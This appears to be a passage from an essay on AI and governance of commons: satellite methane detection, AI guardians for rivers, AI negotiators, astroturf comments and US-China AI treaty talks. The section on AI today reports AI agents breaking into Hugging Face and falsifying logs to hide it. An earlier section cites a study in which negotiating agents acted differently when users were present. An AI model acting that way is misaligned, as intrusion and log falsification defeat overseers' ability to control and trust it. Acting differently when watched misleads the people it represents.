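If people lost most of their leverage, a commons might have to rely on AI systems designed to protect it. Such a system could look for damage and report it. It could represent a client, such as a person or a river, in court or in a negotiation. Or it could work for a company but still give weight to outsiders' interests, for example by refusing to arrange a profitable deal that would poison people downstream. AI systems already look for pollution, and in small trials they have negotiated on people's behalf. Getting them to protect outsiders from their own users is still mostly a proposal.

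### Finding leaks from orbit

Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, is an invisible and powerful greenhouse gas. It absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so an instrument in orbit can detect a leak by measuring sunlight reflected from the ground. Some rocks and roofs absorb similar wavelengths, which makes them easy to mistake for a plume of methane.

UNEP runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which looks for large leaks in satellite data and notifies the people concerned. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) describes the AI system that first screens some of those data, flagging possible plumes for people to check before UNEP contacts anyone. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) uses a similar approach on data from EMIT, a NASA instrument for studying mineral dust from the International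 Space Station. Its model uses the shape of a plume as well as the spectrum at each point, so it can detect weaker leaks, separate overlapping plumes and find many that had previously gone undetected.

People still have to check the results because leaks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a plume. A model that finds 90% of the plumes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images will flag 90 real plumes and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts will be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to almost half.

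Satellites can trace methane to individual sites, whereas the air-sampling stations that exposed the illegal CFC-11 could only narrow the source to a few provinces. But UNEP cannot make a company repair a leak, so either a government has to order the repair or the company has to want to make it. It also matters who owns the system, since an oil company with the same software could find its own leaks and say nothing about them. And someone first had to decide that methane was worth looking for, since a model trained to recognise methane would not have warned anyone about CFCs in 1973.

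### A guardian for a river

In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone asked why a polluted river could not sue. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* he pointed out that courts counted damage to a river only as damage to the people who used it. If the landowners downstream accepted a payment or never went to court, the pollution continued. Stone wanted three changes:

- someone could bring a case in the river's own name;
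- the court would count the injury to the river itself;
- any compensation would be spent on the river, for example to restock it with fish.

Stone proposed that courts appoint a guardian for a river, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. An environmental group could apply to be the guardian. Some readers objected that nobody knows what a river wants. Stone answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water, and that company directors claim to know what "the corporation" wants on weaker evidence. The US Supreme Court was then considering whether the Sierra Club, an environmental group, could sue over a planned ski resort in a Californian valley. The club lost, but Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue.

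New Zealand put a version of this idea into law in 2017, to settle a dispute over the Whanganui River that Māori tribes had pursued since the 1870s. The law makes the river a legal person, from the mountains to the sea. Two people act for it, one nominated by the tribes with interests in the river and one by the government. The settlement also included a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. But the law left existing private rights in place, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters.

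An AI guardian could read every application to build or discharge waste along a river, compare it with sensor readings and draft an objection within minutes, which two people with a small staff cannot do. It would be less help when the river's interests conflict. Removing an old weir, for instance, might let fish through but also stir up polluted mud. New Zealand deals with such choices partly through the people it appoints, since the tribes regard the river as an ancestor and have lived beside it for centuries. A program cannot gain that relationship from sensor data, though human guardians could use the program as an assistant.

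A river also cannot monitor its representative. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that AI agents in two-sided negotiations could behave substantially differently when the user was present. Even a passive user made some difference, and the experiments did not fully explain why. The users were simulated, so real people might have a different effect. Still, tests with an attentive client may be a poor guide to how an agent would represent a river.

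The Whanganui River flows through a single country, whose courts can enforce the river's rights. Stone later proposed guardians for the oceans and other commons outside any state's control, but governments would have to agree to hear those guardians. A guardian that used AI would need the same agreement.

### A representative for everyone

People could have AI representatives too. Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment recommends developing them, but in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit doubts they would be enough. As an illustration, he supposes that people now hold 60% of the "agency" in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. If everyone gets a loyal AI representative, companies and states will presumably get them too, and whoever pays for more computing power will have the better one.

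Rich opponents already hire better lawyers, and Kulveit thinks AI makes the problem worse. Companies currently rely on people to think for them, and another person can sometimes outwit even a very good lawyer. A cheap AI model would have less chance against an expensive one with far more computing power. Even if all the models were equally good, a company could make its agents share information and follow one plan, while individuals' agents would pursue different aims. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, though he still expects personal representatives to help a little.

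A small experiment by the AI company Anthropic supports his point about unequal models. In December 2025, 69 of its employees each had $100 to spend in an office market, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then did all the bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes four versions of the market. Two used only Opus, the stronger model, and two mixed Opus with the weaker Haiku. Opus agents got better prices, and the people represented by Haiku did not notice they were losing out.

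Employees trading goods with colleagues had little at stake, so the experiment does not show how wide the gap would be between a chemical company and a fishing village. But people cannot replace a representative if they don't know it is failing them.

One reader of Kulveit's post replied that the government should run the system. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI, have these AIs debate under fixed rules in a giant parliament, and ban private competition. That would deal with unequal computing power, but only a government that already wanted its citizens to have equal influence would set it up.

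Another reader argued that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate far better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantage. This argument is stronger for a commons than for most causes, because almost everyone loses from a thinner ozone layer. Millions of agents might agree on a boycott in an afternoon, but they could not boycott a coolant that only data centres buy.

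A third reader asked why companies would do things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Shareholders need clean air, but so did Hardin's polluter, who polluted anyway because he bore only a small part of the harm he caused.

### Counting people outside the bargain

A representative that serves its client faithfully will help the client pollute if that is what the client wants. Suppose AI agents for two companies can make a deal worth 10 to each company, and the deal does 30 worth of damage to people outside it. Let *g* be the companies' total gain, *h* the harm to outsiders and *w* the weight the agents give to that harm, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they count it in full. The agents go ahead when

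*g* > *w* × *h*

In this case the agents make the deal only if 20 exceeds 30*w*, so they refuse it only if *w* is at least two-thirds. Agents that gave outsiders half weight would make the deal, although it leaves companies and outsiders together 10 worse off.

Researchers could estimate *w* by offering agents the same deal with steadily greater harm to outsiders and noting when they refuse. Neither Anthropic's market nor the study of users' presence did this. Anthropic's agents negotiated deals between buyers and sellers, and each game in the other study had one agent facing a single counterparty.

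Even an experiment that included outsiders would provide only limited evidence about real institutions. The researcher would have to tell the agents about the harm, whereas CFC makers and their customers did business for decades before anyone knew about the damage to the ozone layer. Real companies could also replace agents that turned down profitable deals with another developer's agents, so agents with a low *w* would get most of the work.

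In *Constraining the Technosphere*, Rogers (2026) argues that AI systems should be required to refuse to help with anything that would break ecological limits. He argues that training AI on people's preferences cannot protect the biosphere, because a person who rates a single answer cannot judge what would happen if a system gave millions like it. People also say they want clean air but buy things that pollute it. In his proposed design, Biosphere Sentinel, software would translate ordinary language into formal statements that a program could check against the limits, and the AI system would refuse if any were broken. He thinks voluntary restraint by individual laboratories is unstable, so he wants outsiders to be able to verify the rules.

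Rogers has not yet tested the design, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. He acknowledges that the translation step still has to be shown to be accurate and hard to fool. Fixed limits also protect only against known dangers. Before 1974, an AI system following the best available ecological rules would have helped a company sell CFCs, which chemists valued because they were safe to handle.

### Letters from people who did not write them

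AI can also help people fake public concern. Barry Commoner thought parents' letters about fallout impressed senators in 1963 because the parents plainly understood the subject. AI can now write any number of equally informed letters, including letters in the names of people who know nothing about fallout.

Two disputes over air pollution in California suggest how this might work, although nobody has proved that AI wrote the public comments in either. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would set fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. It estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The district usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. The board rejected the rules by seven votes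 to five.

The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas company, and he did not answer questions about who had paid. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written these emails, though his company uses it to write them in other campaigns.

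Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Five replied. Two said they had sent their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that those three might have forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the agency was right to draw no conclusion about the whole batch. Staff had other grounds for suspicion, including an email that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted.

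Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink claimed they had made a "massive difference", but in a sponsored article promoting the campaign. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* gives other reasons the board might have hesitated. A federal prosecutor had warned that he would challenge penalties on gas appliances in court, and many opponents at the meeting worried about cost.

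*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a San Francisco Bay Area business group, paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters about a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The letters complained about the cost to homeowners and asked for more economic studies. In the spring of 2026, the air agency's staff recommended a year's delay. Chevron, an oil company and council member, gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which the council campaigned against the rule, and neither has explained what the money was for. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written the letters attributed to them. The council denied that the campaign used AI (*California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

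Both air agencies have considered replacing emailed comments with a website. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate in March 2026, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the Los Angeles rules.

*SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor approved on 30 September, forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" and "members of the public" who can take part under seven laws on public records, meetings and regulation, including the state's main law on environmental review. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not send many more than an ordinary person would.

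The ban on impersonation might not have stopped either campaign, because the organisers deny using AI and letters can be forged without it. An older law on bots covers only deception meant to sell something or influence an election, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

Officials can catch some forged letters by writing back. Takemura recounts that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. An agency with 20,000 letters could check a random few hundred, but it would need a much higher reply rate than the 3% in Los Angeles. If officials cannot tell which letters are real, they may start to ignore all of them, which would most hurt people who have no lobbyist and can only write letters.

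### Who appointed the advocate?

Nobody appointed Molina and Rowland to speak for the ozone layer. They did not need a mandate, because they published an argument that anyone could check or ignore. An AI system that reports a methane leak does not need much of a mandate either. But a system that can file a lawsuit, accept terms for a client or refuse a request has power over other people, who can fairly ask where it got that power.

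| Advocate | Who instructs it | Who can replace it | Why others must listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Whanganui's guardians | New Zealand's parliament, through the 2017 law | The tribes and the government, by nominating someone else | The river has rights in New Zealand's courts |
| A personal AI representative | Its user, within limits set by its developer | Its user, if the user notices a problem | They need not, unless the user has leverage |
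| An AI system with built-in ecological limits | Whoever writes the limits | Its developer, or a regulator with power over the developer | Users cannot get its help with anything that breaks the limits |

California's new law would leave an AI guardian with little independence. The guardian could not submit a comment in its own right, and one person could not use it to object to every permit in the state, although reading and writing tirelessly would be its main strength. The law's stated reason for the exclusion is that public participation presupposes consciousness, moral agency, judgment and membership in the political community. A company has no consciousness either, yet California counts it as a person. A better reason to treat the two differently is that a company's directors must answer for what it does. An AI guardian could meet that standard if a named person or organisation took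 responsibility for it, but they would then be the real guardian.

Built-in limits are harder to justify. They matter most when users want something harmful, and a limit that those users can switch off will not stop them. But if nobody can change the limits, nobody can correct a mistake. The Montreal Protocol's controls on CFCs needed an exemption for asthma inhalers, and governments were able to add one. An AI system with a fixed rule against CFCs might have refused to help make the inhalers.

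Governments could set the limits together and revise them on expert advice, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with their timetable for CFCs. Voters could then remove the people who set the limits, at least in democracies. But governments that wanted to keep polluting could also vote to loosen the limits.

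## Who plays these parts over AI today?

AI development is not a commons, but it gives rivals a similar problem. All might be safer if everyone held back, but none wants to do so alone. The harm can also cross borders, as fallout did. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Scientists, companies and governments have all proposed some kind of restraint.

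### Experts who work for the companies

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The programmer and blogger Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

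They were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi strongly endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The US government could therefore already restrain American companies, but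 not their foreign rivals.

Most of the scientists who warned about ozone loss did not work for companies that made CFCs. Molina and Rowland worked at a university, and Farman at a public research body. The AI signatories are more like the two DuPont scientists whose 1986 review helped change their employer's position. Insiders can see unreleased products and talk to the people in charge. But outsiders cannot easily check insiders' warnings, and may suspect that a company calling its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

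The signatories have leverage that Molina and Rowland lacked, because their employers need their labour. They could refuse to work, although in the letter they only make a request. That leverage may not last. If AI systems take over the research, a company will lose less when its researchers leave.

Experts also disagree about the danger far more than atmospheric chemists did about ozone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI within 100 years at 14.4% on average. Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because people define catastrophe differently and often give no time frame. But a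 government that multiplied the harm by its probability would value restraint over 1,400 times more if it used the survey's average than if it used LeCun's figure. Forecasts of ozone loss also changed a great deal, but scientists could test them by measuring the ozone overhead.

### Support without much leverage

Surveys suggest that many people would support limits on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data for most other countries. The results also depend on what a survey asks. One survey that Grey and Segerie reproduce asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match humans across most tasks, and offered four answers, from never to as fast as possible. Someone who chose "Eventually, but not soon" might want a treaty, or might just want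 companies to be more careful.

Parents who feared fallout could write to their senators and urge them to approve the Partial Test Ban Treaty. There is less evidence that voters have influenced governments on AI. American officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models under export controls, but those restrictions are weak evidence of public pressure.

Farmers have enough leverage that Trump said he would ask Xi Jinping to "do more for our farmers" when the two met in Shenzhen in November 2026. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said a farm deal could help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Yet at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said he would not allow any "globalist" regulation or anything else that could restrain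 AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He evidently did not expect voters to punish him for that the way farmers might punish him over trade.

### Could a company profit from a limit?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

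Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

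On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Most European governments relied on voluntary codes for CFCs in the early 1980s, and companies in those countries went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

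DuPont could back a ban on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements at a higher price. No AI company has an equivalent product that customers would buy only if governments banned the most capable models. A leading company could still gain from a limit that stopped its rivals from catching up but let it keep selling its existing models.

Willison notes that shortly before the July letter, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic cited the danger that people would misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitators, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules protected companies that invested in substitutes. The two motives are compatible, but competitors who are behind will notice the commercial one.

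Governments that are behind in AI will also notice if a limit would keep them behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It summarises one explanation for the plan's failure, which is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and China might see a limit that froze that gap the same way.

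### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China have added to their agreements on AI in small steps:

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | To start a dialogue between the governments |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | To hold the next talks in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
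| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Americans call these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

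Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has been the most visible American advocate of the US-China AI dialogue. After the Beijing summit, he said its purpose was partly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two sides planned to compare how they test models before release (UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). He has access to the president, which Paul Daniels, the American diplomat behind the Antarctic Treaty, had to work to get. But Bessent also wants American companies to stay ahead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

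Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by China's state news agency that Xi asked Trump to help keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the broader claim that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the only specific rule Bessent described was about military decisions.

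The incident channel may be the most practical result. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

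### Limits that leave the race running

The ban on open-air nuclear tests removed most of the fallout but let the arms race continue through underground testing. The Shenzhen agreement would likewise let competition over AI continue. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both countries can keep building more capable military AI as long as a person is involved before a major operation begins. That person might plan the operation or spend a few seconds approving an AI system's plan.

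The agreement is also harder to check than the test ban. American sensors could detect a Soviet explosion from thousands of miles away, but they cannot show whether a Chinese officer made a decision or only signed off on it. The agreement might still prevent an accidental war if both governments fear one enough to keep to it.

A limit on computing power would restrict development more directly. Finke considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. He points out that even a low cap would not stop progress, because developers would keep finding better training data and methods. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after three years a developer under the cap could achieve what would once have taken eight times as much computing power.

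Such a cap could still allow more time for safety research, which the July letter's signatories want, but nobody knows how much of AI's danger the cap would remove.

### Which treaties make good models?

Grey and Segerie attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. They think AI could use similar arrangements but is harder to govern because it changes faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives competitors a more immediate advantage. They make Montreal sound a little easier than it was, since in 1987 scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole and most of the substitutes were not ready. Supporters of restraint on AI therefore do not need all of these conditions in place before they start.

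Treaties need something definite to limit. CFCs were a short list of chemicals with a few main uses, so governments could replace them one use at a time. AI is a general-purpose technology, and a model that helps design a medicine may also help design a weapon. Critics whom Hatz reviews make the same objection to nuclear comparisons. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the history is still useful, because it can show what will not work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

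Some scholars hope to control AI through advanced chips, as governments control nuclear technology through uranium and plutonium. The United States already restricts the chips China can buy, but it does so to stay ahead. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it can still buy while it tries to develop its own. If China succeeds, governments will find it harder to enforce a treaty by controlling the supply of chips.

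Checking compliance is likely to be the hardest part. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five sets of security agreements and concludes that strong verification was essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme stayed secret until defectors revealed it. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors later confirmed it. People gave the first warning in both cases, but fewer people would know enough to defect or leak if AI systems ran a secret project.

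Inspections can also reveal secrets. The United States rejected one method of checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty because it feared exposing its companies' confidential information. Hatz describes Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology required close technical contact and a high degree of trust. American and Chinese officials could face the same problem if they move from comparing general testing methods to examining each other's models.

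The proposed models also differ on who should decide. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors include many Chinese companies and universities, favours a system centred on the United Nations. It cites the UN's nuclear agency, the climate panel, the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization as examples. Such a system would give poorer countries more say than the Antarctic Treaty did in 1959, but Trump has ruled out anything like it.

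AI also differs in the benefits that countries would give up by limiting it. Once companies had good substitutes for CFCs, almost nobody wanted CFCs back, so countries gave up little by banning them permanently. AI could bring gains in medicine, science and income, so most proposals for limiting it include a way to end the limits. Finke reviewed the terms of earlier agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

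He recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely continuing development. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. He chose that notice period so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But he warns that developers could prepare for a fixed end date and lobbyists could target it. If renewal needed everyone's agreement, a single member could also end the limits by refusing, as China and Russia ended the Antarctic krill rule.

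### Waiting for a disaster

Writing for Chatham House, a British policy institute, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better treaty design can bring the United States and China together. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty, while China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential models and training methods. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks.

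They published this in March 2026, when they thought the rivalry had stalled talks on global AI governance. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to start their dialogue, so the deadlock was less complete than it seemed. But nothing the two have announced would slow the development of more capable models, and the argument holds on that point.

The history of the three treaties only partly supports this. The Bravo test alarmed people around the world in 1954, but the test ban took another nine years. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders, but their negotiators still failed to reach agreement three months later. The *Exxon Valdez* spill had a quicker effect on Antarctic mining, because Australia and France could stop the mining convention simply by refusing it. A disaster seems to help most when somebody already has workable terms to offer. The United States had been proposing a ban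 on open-air tests for four years before Khrushchev accepted one.

Wilkinson and colleagues similarly warn that crises do not reliably produce good rules. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, give public AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency and build private channels between experts. The US-China incident channel could become one such channel. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning of what happens without this preparation.

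The break-in at Hugging Face was serious enough to make an incident channel look useful, but four months later Trump was still promising to block any restraint on AI. A larger disaster might change his mind or his successor's, but it might also be too large to recover from. Grey and Segerie argue that people cannot learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends their control.

After an AI disaster, people would also have to find out what had gone wrong, and the best evidence might belong to the company that caused it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. The record that revealed the ozone hole belonged to a public research body, which published it even though a CFC maker objected to the part about CFCs.
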